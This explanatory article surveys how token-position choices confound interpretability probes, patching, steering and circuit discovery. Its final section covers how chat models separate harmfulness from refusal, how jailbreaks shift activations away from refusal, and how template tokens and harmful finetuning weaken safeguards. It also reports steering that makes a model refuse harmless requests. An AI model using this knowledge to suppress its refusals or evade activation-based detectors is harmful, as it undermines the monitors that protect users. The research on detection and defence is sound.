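# Token-position confounds in explaining model behaviour and detecting misbehaviour

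## Tokens, activations and the ways position can mislead

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, turns text into a series of internal vectors and uses them to predict what text comes next. Interpretability researchers, who study how these models work inside, read the vectors to explain why a model behaved as it did. Developers have also begun to read them to catch users who want help with an attack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind detectors of this kind that Google runs in Gemini.

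A language model computes separate vectors, called activations, for each token, or small piece of text. Researchers who read or alter activations must therefore choose which tokens to use, and that choice can distort the result. A detector may respond to the position where misbehaviour happened to occur in the examples, or miss misbehaviour because it checks a few words too late. A position confound occurs when the choice or distribution of token positions produces a result that researchers attribute to the behaviour or concept under study.

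### From text to activations

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and control symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates* stresses that a chat model only continues one sequence of tokens. The chat template separates the speakers with fixed tokens that mark where each message begins and ends.

Suppose a user asks "Which is bigger, the moon or the sun?" and the model replies "The sun." Many models use a format descended from OpenAI's Chat Markup Language, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. In that format, the conversation is 22 tokens long, assuming one token per word or punctuation mark and no system message.

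| Index | Tokens | Place in the format |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | a marker that opens a message, the word "user", a line break | user header |
| 4–12 | Which · is · bigger · , · the · moon · or · the · sun | user's message |
| 13 | ? | last user token |
| 14–15 | a marker that closes the message, a line break | post-instruction tokens |
| 16–18 | a marker that opens a message, the word "assistant", a line break | post-instruction tokens (assistant header) |
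| 19–21 | The · sun · . | response |
| 22 | a marker that closes the message | end of the response |

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "post-instruction tokens" for all the template tokens between the user's message and the reply, here 14 to 18. These include the assistant header, which marks whose turn it is. Without it, some models continue the user's message. Templates differ, even between models trained from the same base, so "the last token of the prompt" may be a line break in one model and a closing bracket symbol in another.

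Each token starts out as a vector that stands for its vocabulary entry. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Interpretability researchers call this running state the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is what "activation" usually means here. With *x*ᵢ for the activation at token *i*, one layer does two things:

*y*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + Attention(*x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ)

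new *x*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ + MLP(*y*ᵢ)

The MLP is a small network that works on one token's vector alone. Only attention moves information between tokens, and at token *i* it can use only *i* and the tokens before it. Engineers call this causal attention. A model with 32 layers computes 704 of these vectors for the 22 tokens above, and the ones at "moon" (token 9) would be the same if the user had gone on to write "or a grapefruit". *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) gives another example. In "Tim loves tea", the model cannot copy "tea" back into the activation at "Tim", so it has to answer "Who loves tea?" in some other way.

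From token 13 onwards, every activation can contain any information about the question, but what it actually contains depends on what training led the model to put there.

### Probes, patching and steering

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect some property, such as harmful intent. The simplest type, the linear probe, multiplies an activation *h* by a learned vector *w* and adds a constant: score = *w*·*h* + *b*. The probe flags scores above a chosen threshold. Every token has an activation and therefore a score, so the developer must either pick a readout position or combine the scores with a pooling rule. Kramár and colleagues take activations from one layer in the middle of the model and set the threshold on separate validation data, weighing false alarms against misses.

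Two measures of a probe's quality are common in this literature. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples that the probe flags. For example, a probe might score three harmful prompts at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. A threshold of 0.5 flags one of the three harmless prompts. If every score is 0.5 higher at another token, the AUROC there is still 0.89, but the same threshold flags all three harmless prompts. A change of position can therefore make a detector useless at its original threshold without changing its AUROC.

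Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information that a probe finds in its activations. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one activation, at a chosen layer and token, with the saved one. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. The introductory *PatchLens* (2026) notes that, in practice, researchers repeat this across many layers, positions and prompt pairs. Copying an activation from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction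 tests whether it is necessary. When two components can each substitute for the other, either one is sufficient and neither is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a patching result holds only for the kinds of prompt used in the experiment.

Steering changes behaviour by adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues built one by averaging the activations for harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless requests. They did this at every layer and every post-instruction token, which gives 160 candidate vectors for the template above and a 32-layer model, and kept the one that worked best on validation prompts. When they added it during harmless requests, the models refused; one declined to list the health benefits of yoga. Steering requires choosing both where to extract the vector and where to add it. Arditi and colleagues extracted it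 at a single template token but added it at all tokens, and a direction found at one position may not have the same effect at another.

### Three senses of position

"Position" can mean an absolute index, an order among similar items, or a structural slot. In the user's question, the index of "sun" is 12. In order, it is the second of the two bodies named, after the moon. Its slot is the final word of the user's message. Adding a twenty-token system message in front raises the index to 32 but leaves the order and slot unchanged. If the user asks about "the sun or the moon" instead, all three change.

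Slots don't have to come from the chat template. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) labels spans of text by their role, so "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject, even though they differ in length. The paper points out that, outside tightly templated data, the same index may not have the same meaning in two examples.

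Models get information about position from more than one source. Most current ones use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which makes the attention between two tokens depend on the distance between them. Some newer designs use RoPE only in layers that attend to a short window and omit it from layers that attend to the whole text. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) found in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* that probes could recover a notion of absolute position even from models with no positional encoding. They conjecture that causal attention lets a model estimate how many tokens come before each one. In experiments in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), causal attention alone let models learn a preference for the start of a sequence, but not for the end.

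Activations also encode an item's position in a list. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) gave small models lists of 20 items and trained a linear probe to predict each item's position from its activation. The probe was right about 95% of the time in a model with RoPE in every layer and about 83% of the time in one whose long-range layers had no RoPE, compared with 5% for guessing. A probe intended to detect harm or deception can therefore pick up position too.

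A mechanism, probe or steering effect is position-bound if it holds only at particular positions or slots, and position-general if it holds wherever the relevant content occurs. A position-bound mechanism is not a problem in itself. Chat training puts the same template tokens at the same point in every conversation, so it would be surprising if models never used them for specific functions. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found two positions that seem to serve different functions. Activations at the last user token group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last post-instruction token group by whether the model goes on to refuse.

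A mechanism can also be tied to one kind of position but not another. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the assistant header again partway through a response and found a strong signal of harmfulness at the inserted tokens, far clearer than at the surrounding text. The signal appeared at whatever index the header was placed, so it depends on the slot but not on the index. Someone who tested only the slot would call the signal position-bound, while someone who tested only the index would call it general.

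### Three errors

Position may correlate with the label in the data. If a dataset's deceptive examples all come from the tenth reply of a conversation and its honest examples all come from the first, a probe can separate them perfectly by detecting how late the reply comes. Held-out examples from the same source will not expose the problem, because they share the pattern. The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* makes a broader point about probes for harm, which is that AUROC on familiar data often misleads because a linear direction can exploit superficial wording or structure. Position is one such structural cue, and controls that break its link with the label can rule it out.

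Another mistake is to look for a real signal at a token where it is absent. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) criticise the common practice of training truth probes on the last token of a statement. In "Boston is in the US." that token is the full stop, and the practice assumes that its activations preserve the model's verdict on the statement. Probes can also report a signal where none exists. In the paper's case study, some probes gave confident verdicts at words like "the" and "city", before the statement had said anything true or false. These verdicts cannot reflect the statement's truth, because under causal attention the activations before "US" would be identical if the sentence ended in "Peru".

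Evidence from generated answers also supports this. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reports a strong signal of correctness just after the prompt, which fades as the response goes on and peaks again at the tokens that hold the exact answer. This matters little in the two-word reply above, because the relevant token is "sun" and the token right after an answer worked about as well. In a paragraph-long reply, the last token may be far from the answer. No single position is best in every case. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests probes for a model's unspoken recognition that it is being tested. The best overall position was the assistant header, with a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Deeper in the model's reasoning, scores fell near chance on two of the benchmarks, but on another a probe reached 0.86 a few tokens into the response.

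A weak probe score does not prove that the signal is absent. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Probes trained on the earlier version lost much of their sensitivity at the last prompt token of the later version. New probes trained on the later version could still recover the information at that token, though somewhat less well in most of the model families. Much of the information had changed form rather than vanished, so it is worth training a new probe at the same token before concluding that the signal is missing.

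Researchers can also find a mechanism at one position and wrongly report it as general. Early studies of how models recall paired items (who loves which food, say) used lists of two or three pairs and found that models retrieve an item by its order in the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues extended the lists to 20 pairs. Models still retrieved items by order in the first and last places, but in the middle, order accounted for only about a fifth of their behaviour, and they also relied on the content of the pairs. The early finding was correct for short lists, but it would be a mistake to report it without that limit.

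Some researchers state this limit. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), a study of the layers at which concepts take shape, reads one fixed token, by default the final one, and acknowledges that its boundaries may not carry over to concepts that a model encodes elsewhere. When the limit isn't stated, templated prompts often make it hard to notice. If every prompt in an experiment has the form "The Colosseum is in", with landmark names of equal length, the landmark always has the same index, order and slot. Patching at that token can show that the model uses the information there, but not which of these three the mechanism depends on, if any.

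## Deciding whether a circuit is tied to particular positions

Patching a single activation can show where a model holds a piece of information, but a whole behaviour usually depends on many components that act at several tokens and pass results to one another. Interpretability researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the token embeddings, the MLPs, the attention heads (several run in parallel in each attention layer) and the final output scores. An edge joins two nodes when one takes the other's output as input. A circuit is the part of this graph that performs a particular task.

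In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the circuit that GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, uses for indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Some heads act at the second "John" and detect that the name has appeared before. The S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") act at the last token, "to". They read from the second "John" and turn the attention of a final group, the name mover heads, away from that name. The name movers then copy "Mary" to the output. The paper lists each of the circuit's 26 heads with the token where it acts, and these pairs make up only 1.1% of all head-token pairs.

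To check a circuit, researchers switch off everything outside it. Wang and colleagues did this by replacing the other activations with averages from sentences that had three unrelated names. A circuit is faithful if it alone performs the task as well as the full model, complete if it contains every node the model uses, and minimal if it contains no irrelevant ones. Their circuit failed the hardest of these tests. One complication was that some backup heads copy names only when the regular name-mover heads are knocked out.

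Researchers have automated the search for circuits because tracing them by hand is slow. Many of the automatic methods do not distinguish between token positions, so any head included in the circuit is included at every position. These methods therefore cannot be used to identify a mechanism that is tied to particular positions.

### Scoring edges with gradients

An exact search applies activation patching to one edge at a time, with a separate run for each. The researcher replaces the activation passed along the edge with its value from a counterfactual sentence (here, one with different names) and records the change in a metric *M*. For this task, *M* is the output score of "Mary" minus that of "John". Haklay and colleagues count about 593,000 edges on average for GPT-2 small on these sentences, when every token has its own copy of each node, and nearly 26 million for Llama-3-8B.

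Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced in 2023, estimates all these effects at once. It runs the model on both sentences and stores the output *z* of every node. A backward pass on the original sentence then gives the gradient of *M*, which is the rate at which *M* changes as the input to each node changes. For an edge *e* from node *u* to node *v*, the estimate is:

*g*(*e*) = *M*(*x* with *e* patched) − *M*(*x*) ≈ (*z*′ᵤ − *z*ᵤ) · ∇ᵥ*M*(*x*)

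Here *x* is the original sentence and *z*′ᵤ is the output of *u* on the counterfactual one. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, the output of *u* changed by (0.5, −1.0), and the gradient at *v* was (0.4, 0.1). The estimated effect would be 0.5 × 0.4 − 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1.

The formula assumes that *M* changes linearly between the two activations, which is often false. A common fix is to average the gradient over several points between the original and the counterfactual. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, measured how far circuits of many sizes depart from the full model's behaviour, with 0 as the ideal. For the small model Qwen-2.5 on indirect object identification, averaging cut the departure from 0.15 to 0.02, while random circuits scored 0.72. On GPT-2 small, averaging made no difference (0.03 either way). Both versions estimate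 the effect of each edge in isolation, so neither measures what happens when several edges change together.

### What a sum over positions hides

A position-blind method adds up an edge's effects over all tokens before deciding whether to keep it. Take three edges in a four-token prompt:

| Edge | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Sum | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
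| B | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Summing effects across tokens ranks edge A last, because its strong effects at two tokens have opposite signs and nearly cancel. It falls below even edge B, which never contributes more than 0.2 at any token. Taking absolute values before summing would correct A's ranking by raising its total to 1.1, but edge C would still rank below B, even though C's single effect is three times as large as any of B's. A small circuit built from the original sums would keep B and drop A and C, the two edges whose effects are concentrated at particular tokens.

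Haklay and colleagues tested how much the ranking of edges depends on the way scores are combined across positions, using GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. When they switched from signed sums to absolute values, 17.1% of the edges in the top 1% changed, compared with 3.9% when they kept the method fixed and varied the subset of data. Switching between total effect and largest effect changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% across data subsets. Most of the top edges therefore stay the same under either method, but about one in six depends on how the researcher combines positions.

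Their alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching, scores an edge separately at each token. The formula above applies only when both nodes are at the same token, so the method needs another way to score attention, which moves information between tokens. At each token, an attention head compares a query vector with the key vectors of that token and earlier ones. The match determines how much of each token's value vector the head takes in. Haklay and colleagues treat the query, key and value as three separate edges. To score one, they recompute the head's output with only that vector swapped for its counterfactual version, and multiply the change by the gradient at the head's output. In the Mary and John sentence, this can separate an S-inhibition head's attention to the second "John" from the information it takes from that token.

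They then build the circuit backwards from the output at the last token. At each step they add the edge leading into the circuit that has the largest absolute score. At the end they remove any node with no path back to the input.

The first trial used the "greater-than" task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Every prompt has the same number of tokens and the same type of word at each index, so scores for a given position, such as token 7, can be averaged over the dataset. The position-aware circuits were as faithful as position-blind ones, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of that reduction comes from how edges are counted, since a position-blind circuit that needs an edge at one token has to include it at every token, but the model evidently didn't need the extra copies.

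### Lining up inputs of different length

Ordinary text has no such alignment. Wang and colleagues had used 15 sentence templates and picked out by hand a few tokens with the same role in all of them, such as the two occurrences of the subject. Haklay and colleagues generalise this with a dataset schema, an ordered list of labelled spans that together cover every prompt. Their schema for the Mary and John sentences is:

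*prefix* (When) · *indirect object* (Mary) · *and* · *first subject* (John) · *next token* (went) · *first action* (to the store,) · *second subject* (John) · *second action* (gave a drink) · *to*

Each span acts as a single position in an abstract graph. The score of an abstract edge is the sum of the scores of all token-level edges between its two spans, averaged over the examples. To test the finished circuit on a sentence, the researchers expand each abstract edge into all its token-level edges.

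A badly chosen schema brings back the errors it is meant to remove. Scores are still summed within each span, so opposite effects at two tokens can cancel, and one important token can bring its whole span into the circuit. Haklay and colleagues saw a case of this when a language model wrote a schema for the greater-than task. It put all four digits of the starting year in one span, although only the last two set the lower limit for the answer. Small circuits built on this schema were less faithful than those built on a human schema that separated the century from the last two digits, but larger circuits were more faithful.

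The dataset also contains sentences that begin "When John and Mary", where the repeated name comes first. A schema could cover both orders by placing the two opening names in one span, but this would blend the signal from the name the model should output with the signal from the name it should avoid. Haklay and colleagues therefore analysed the two orders as separate datasets.

Writing schemas by hand requires knowing both the task and the model, so they automated it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude receives three groups of five examples, drafts a schema for each group, and merges the drafts. It then tries to apply the merged schema to all 15 examples, and the process restarts if it fails on 20% or more. In an improved version, the prompt also marks the tokens that most affect the studied model's output, so that these tokens can have their own spans. The marks come from a gradient-based attribution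 score, and such scores can themselves favour certain positions.

The researchers counted a circuit as faithful on an example if it predicted the same next token as the full model. On every task, position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than position-blind ones. The schemas differed less:

| Task | Model | Generated schema with sensitivity marks, compared with a human one |
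|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | no significant difference in faithfulness |
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small | close match |
| Indirect object identification | Llama-3-8B | slightly more faithful |
| Winobias | Llama-3-8B | comparable |

Winobias tests for gender bias in deciding whom a pronoun refers to. In one sentence, a doctor offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them", and a biased model takes "she" to be the nurse. Llama-3-8B gave the biased answer to 64.8% of such sentences, and the researchers built the circuit from those errors alone. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to explaining misbehaviour, and the position-aware method worked there too. The Llama-3-8B result for indirect object identification is a small reason for caution about reusing schemas. The human schema came from work on GPT-2 small, and Haklay and colleagues suggest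 that it may fit the larger model less well.

These results show that the circuits do different work at different tokens but, as with other templated prompts, they do not show which kind of position matters. A schema fixes the order of the spans, so the first "John" is always both the subject and the second name. Separating the two requires prompts in which the subject's first mention is not the second name.

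### Second name or fourth token?

The S-inhibition heads could mark the name to avoid by passing along either the name itself ("not John") or its position in the sentence ("not the second name"). Wang and colleagues found evidence of both a token signal and a position signal. Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment on their own sentences, then asked whether the two signals can be separated.

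The method is to take the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads from a counterfactual sentence and patch them into a run on the original. With two names there are three useful counterfactuals. One moves the repeated name to the other place, another keeps the place but repeats the other name, and the third changes both. Mueller and colleagues then fitted a linear formula to the difference between the scores of the right and wrong names:

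difference = 0.048 + 2.005 × *P* + 0.768 × *T*

*P* is 1 if the patched-in heads carry the original position and −1 if they carry the opposite one, and *T* does the same for the name. For the original sentence "When Mary and John …, John gave", the formula gives these predictions, where a positive number favours "Mary", the right answer:

| Sentence that supplies the heads' outputs | Repeated name | Its place | Predicted difference |
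|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John …, John gave | John | second | 2.82 |
| John and Mary …, Mary gave | Mary | second | 1.29 |
| John and Mary …, John gave | John | first | −1.19 |
| Mary and John …, Mary gave | Mary | first | −2.73 |

Changing only the name weakens the preference for "Mary", while changing only the position reverses it. Position has more than twice the effect of the name, and Wang and colleagues found nearly the same ratio in their data (2.31 to 0.99).

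Mueller and colleagues next tried every way of assigning the two signals to subsets of the four heads. They chose three heads for position (7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, where the first number is the layer) and one for the name (8.10). Head 7.9 belongs to the best group for position, yet by itself it fitted the name signal as well as 8.10 did, with a mean squared error of 2.80 against 2.82. The fit improved when the researchers trained a method called distributed alignment search to pick out directions within the heads' outputs. The error fell from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the name, so single heads probably carry some of both signals. Even the lowest of these errors corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.4 on a scale where the predictions run from −2.7 to 2.8, and the results come from one small model.

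The position signal could still carry either a name's order among the names or its token index. In the example, "John" is both the second name and the fourth token. Nanda argues in *Tiny Mech Interp Projects* that the signal carries the order, a point he credits to Alexandre Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers. He reports that the heads convey the same information in templates where the names have different indexes, and that the signal from one template works when patched into another. If the heads passed on "token 4", that signal should not identify either name in a sentence with the names at tokens 6 and 8.

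Nanda calls such codes emergent positional embeddings. They are coordinates like "second name in the sentence" or "third word" that a model computes, as opposed to the token index built into its design. They would be efficient, because specifying which of two names to avoid takes one bit, whereas the name itself could be any of hundreds or thousands.

He also spent an afternoon looking for a similar code for words. He gave GPT-2 small a fixed opening of about 19 tokens followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each, and used a probe on an early layer to predict which of the seven words each activation came from. Because the words vary in length, a token's index doesn't determine which word it belongs to. The fourth token belongs to the third word in "tokenizer help apple" (token·izer·help·apple) but to the second in "dramatisation help" (dram·at·isation·help). Among tokens at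 the same index, the probe's predictions clearly tended towards the right word, though much less so for later words.

The probe result is weaker evidence than the patching, as Nanda acknowledges. He didn't balance the indexes across the seven classes, so the probe could partly rely on them. A token that begins with a space also shows that the word is one token long, which makes a later word number more likely. He didn't test whether the model uses the directions that the probe found. The patching result is causal, but he gives no figures for it. With only two names, the "second" is also the "last" and the "most recent", so a patch between two-name templates cannot distinguish between these.

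### Several mechanisms behind one behaviour

Longer lists can, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed their experiments on paired items so that each way of retrieving an answer would produce a different word. A model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The counterfactual prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copy the last token's activation from the counterfactual run into the original run, at a layer where the model has worked out which pair to look up but has not yet fetched the answer. Four outcomes are possible:

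- "Jam" means that the activation carried the order of the pair. Ann came second in the counterfactual, and the second pair in the original ends in jam. This is the positional mechanism.
- "Ale" means that it carried the name Ann, which the original pairs with ale (the lexical mechanism).
- "Pie" means that it carried a pointer to the counterfactual's answer, which the model then found in the original (the reflexive mechanism).
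- "Tea" means that the patch had no effect.

The model might also have output "pie" because the activation already contained the finished answer. To rule this out, the researchers used a counterfactual answer, "cod", that appeared nowhere in the original. The model did not output "cod" when they patched at the same layer, but it did when they patched one layer later. At the earlier layer, the activation held only a pointer to the answer, and the original contained no "cod" for it to point to.

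All three mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In the middle of a long list, order loses most of its influence. The positional mechanism still operates there but is imprecise, so the model often picks a pair near the right one. Which of the other two mechanisms the model then relies on depends on the answer's place in the pair. When the answer is the last item, the model relies mainly on the lexical mechanism. When it is the first, causal attention prevents that item's activation from holding anything about its partner, so the model uses the pointer instead.

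Gur-Arieh and colleagues condensed this into a formula for the score that a model gives to the answer from pair *i*:

score(*i*) = *a* · *N*(*i*; *P*, *σ*²) + *b* · [*i* = *L*] + *c* · [*i* = *R*]

*P*, *L* and *R* are the pairs to which the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point. *N* is a bell curve centred on *P*, and its width *σ* depends on how far along the list *P* is. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the weights *b* and *c* vary with *L* and *R*. The formula was fitted to one small model, Gemma 2 2B, and reproduced its distribution of answers with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. The older account, in which the model simply goes to pair *P*, scored 0.44, which is worse than spreading the guesses evenly (0.50).

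Text length has an effect separate from the number of pairs. Adding filler sentences that mentioned no relevant items left the pattern much the same across a tenfold increase in tokens, but with more filler the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first pair. A circuit found in short prompts may therefore describe the model's behaviour poorly in long ones, even if the number and order of the items stay the same.

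These mechanisms all operate at the last token, but a behaviour can also have mechanisms that operate at different tokens. Activation patching does not separate these well, because overwriting a late activation at the last token erases both what the model computed there and what it had brought in from earlier tokens. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, avoid this by swapping the model's weights instead of its activations. They start with a pretrained model and a copy finetuned on new facts, such as two actors having appeared together in an invented film. They then choose which set of weights processes each token. Later tokens can still attend to everything the earlier ones produced.

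A finetuned model might complete "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" in one of two ways. It could add the fact to the activations at "Brad Pitt" while processing the name, which Nief and colleagues call enrichment, or it could look the fact up at the last token, just before answering, which they call recall. They used the finetuned weights only at the actor's name, only at the last token, at both, or at all other positions, and counted a success if the correct co-star was among the model's top five predictions.

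All four models came close to the accuracy of full finetuning with finetuned weights at both places, and had near-zero accuracy with finetuned weights everywhere else. One place alone was sometimes enough, depending on the model and the sentence. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in the older GPT-2 XL and Pythia, and enrichment seemed strongest in GPT-2 XL. When only the last token lacked the finetuned weights, GPT-2 XL still did fairly well, while the other three fell to near zero. Someone who studied only GPT-2 XL could therefore conclude from sound evidence that models store new facts with the entity, while someone who studied only Gemma could conclude, also from sound evidence, that models look them up at the end.

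The example ends in "with", the preposition that introduces the co-star, so recall might depend on that word rather than on its position. Nief and colleagues tested this with a question ending "A: An actor named", where the last word isn't a preposition. Recall still happened at the last token. The overall pattern also appeared when they finetuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, though each pathway was weaker on its own. The models have at most 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and larger models may divide the computation differently.

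### Criteria for a position-general circuit

These experiments suggest that before researchers call a circuit position-general, they should score edges at each place where the relevant content occurs and check that the same edges matter there, with the same sign and roughly similar strength. A high total score is not enough, as edges B and C in the table showed. If the prompts need a schema, researchers can use a second one with finer spans to check whether the first merged tokens that do different jobs.

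The circuit should also keep working when index, order and slot are each changed separately. In each case, the strongest evidence is a patch from one arrangement into another that has the effect expected from the content. The position signal in indirect object identification survives changes of index, if Nanda's report is right, but not changes of order, because order is the information it carries. The recall that Nief and colleagues found does not depend on which word comes last, but it is still tied to the last slot.

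The range of positions tested matters as much as the number of prompts. Tests should include long lists, items from the middle of those lists, and enough filler to vary the length of the text independently of the number of items.

Finally, researchers should check whether another mechanism can produce the same behaviour. A circuit may be sufficient at every position they test even though the model normally relies on another pathway at some of them. Disabling the circuit at one position at a time, with everything else intact, shows whether the behaviour depends on it there. If the behaviour survives at some positions, either a second mechanism already produces it there or, as with the backup name movers, one became active because of the intervention.

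## Where chat models represent harmfulness and refusal

A model's refusals depend on the post-instruction tokens as well as on the request. When Zhao and colleagues deleted all these tokens from the prompt, instruction-tuned models refused significantly fewer harmful requests. The whole request is already available at the last user token, so the researchers examined what changes between that token and the last post-instruction token.

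Deleting the template is a crude test because a model without an assistant header may not reply to the request at all, which would also lower the refusal rate. The drop in refusals was a good reason to study the template tokens, but it doesn't prove that refusal forms there.

### Two ways of grouping the same requests

Models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so an activation that separates the two groups could represent either harm or refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore also collected harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. None of these exceptions used a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to do what its safety training should prevent. Refused harmful requests and accepted harmless requests formed two reference clusters, and the researchers measured at each layer which cluster the exceptions were closer to.

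| Request | Model's behaviour | Closer cluster at the last user token | Closer cluster at the last post-instruction token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | accepts | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Harmless | refuses | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

Zhao and colleagues themselves raise an objection to interpreting this as evidence that the model represents harmfulness at one token position and refusal at the other. Activations at the last post-instruction token might still cluster by harmfulness, with the model misclassifying these requests. That would explain both the wrong cluster and the wrong behaviour. The model would have to classify a request correctly at one token and incorrectly shortly afterwards, which seems odd, but clustering alone can't rule it out.

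They also repeated the measurement at every post-instruction token and at the three tokens before them. At a token that represents harmfulness, accepted harmful requests should fall near the harmful cluster and refused harmless requests near the harmless one. Only the last user token met both conditions in every model. A researcher who picked a neighbouring token could have missed the pattern.

### Steering along each direction

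Zhao and colleagues computed what they call the harmfulness direction by subtracting the centre of the harmless cluster from that of the harmful one at the last user token. They compared it with the refusal direction, which they extracted at the last post-instruction token. In Llama 2, they reported a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so we can't distinguish the two directions by refusals alone.

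The reply inversion task was designed to separate harmfulness from refusal. The prompt states what the user wants to do, asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "No", which sounds like a refusal, is therefore the right answer for a harmless request.

| Request | Steering | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless (make a cake) | none | No |
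| Harmless | add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Harmless | add the refusal direction | No |
| Harmful (make a bomb) | none | Certainly |
| Harmful | subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | add the refusal direction | No |

The harmless rows are weak evidence about the refusal direction, because a vector with no effect would also leave the answer at "No". In the harmful rows, which are stronger evidence, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". A direction that represented harm should have made "Certainly" more likely. The refusal direction seems to push the model towards words of refusal, regardless of what those words mean in context.

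A commenter on the forum post presenting this work asked whether the "refusal rate" plotted for this task was really the rate of answering "No". If so, the commenter argued, steering had failed to produce a refusal, because a model that refuses would not answer the question at all. This might undermine the claim that the direction mediates refusal. The researchers confirmed that the plot showed the "No" rate and replied that the direction's name describes its function. In their view, finetuning teaches models to refuse by using certain tokens, and the direction mostly carries the signal to produce those tokens. They expected that without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", the model would sometimes decline and sometimes answer with something like "No".

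The exchange doesn't undermine the main result, because the two directions still have opposite effects on the same question. But the "refusal direction" can make a model answer "No, this is harmless" about a bomb, so its name is imprecise.

### Detecting harm that the model doesn't refuse

The separation suggests how some jailbreaks work. Zhao and colleagues found that on jailbreak prompts, activations at the last post-instruction token generally moved away from the refusal cluster, but for some prompts, activations at the last user token still grouped clearly with those of harmful requests. A detector that reads activations at the last user token could therefore catch prompts that the model goes on to obey.

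Their detector, Latent Guard, classifies a request by the cluster its activation falls into. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta finetuned for this purpose. Using activations from Qwen2, Latent Guard detected 75% of harmful requests that had been rewritten to be persuasive, while Llama Guard 3 detected 17.8%. All the prompts in this test were harmful, so it did not measure false alarms. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

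The harmfulness signal also remained largely unchanged after finetuning that taught models to accept harmful requests. This fits the paper's finding that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. Finetuning on one kind of harmful request could therefore weaken refusal in general without changing how the model represents harm.

### The template as a weak point

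In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) treat the template's role as a vulnerability. They studied six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, and paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same token length. Token counts vary by model, so each model had its own set of pairs. Because the lengths match, a difference between harmful and harmless prompts can't come from the template tokens' position in the sequence.

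They first measured each attention head's total attention from the last token of the prompt to the user's message and to the template tokens after it. A substantial minority of heads attended less to the message and more to the template on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Attention weights don't show whether the model uses what it attends to, so they followed up with activation patching. Copying activations from a harmless prompt into a harmful one raised the probability of compliance much more at the template tokens than in the user's message.

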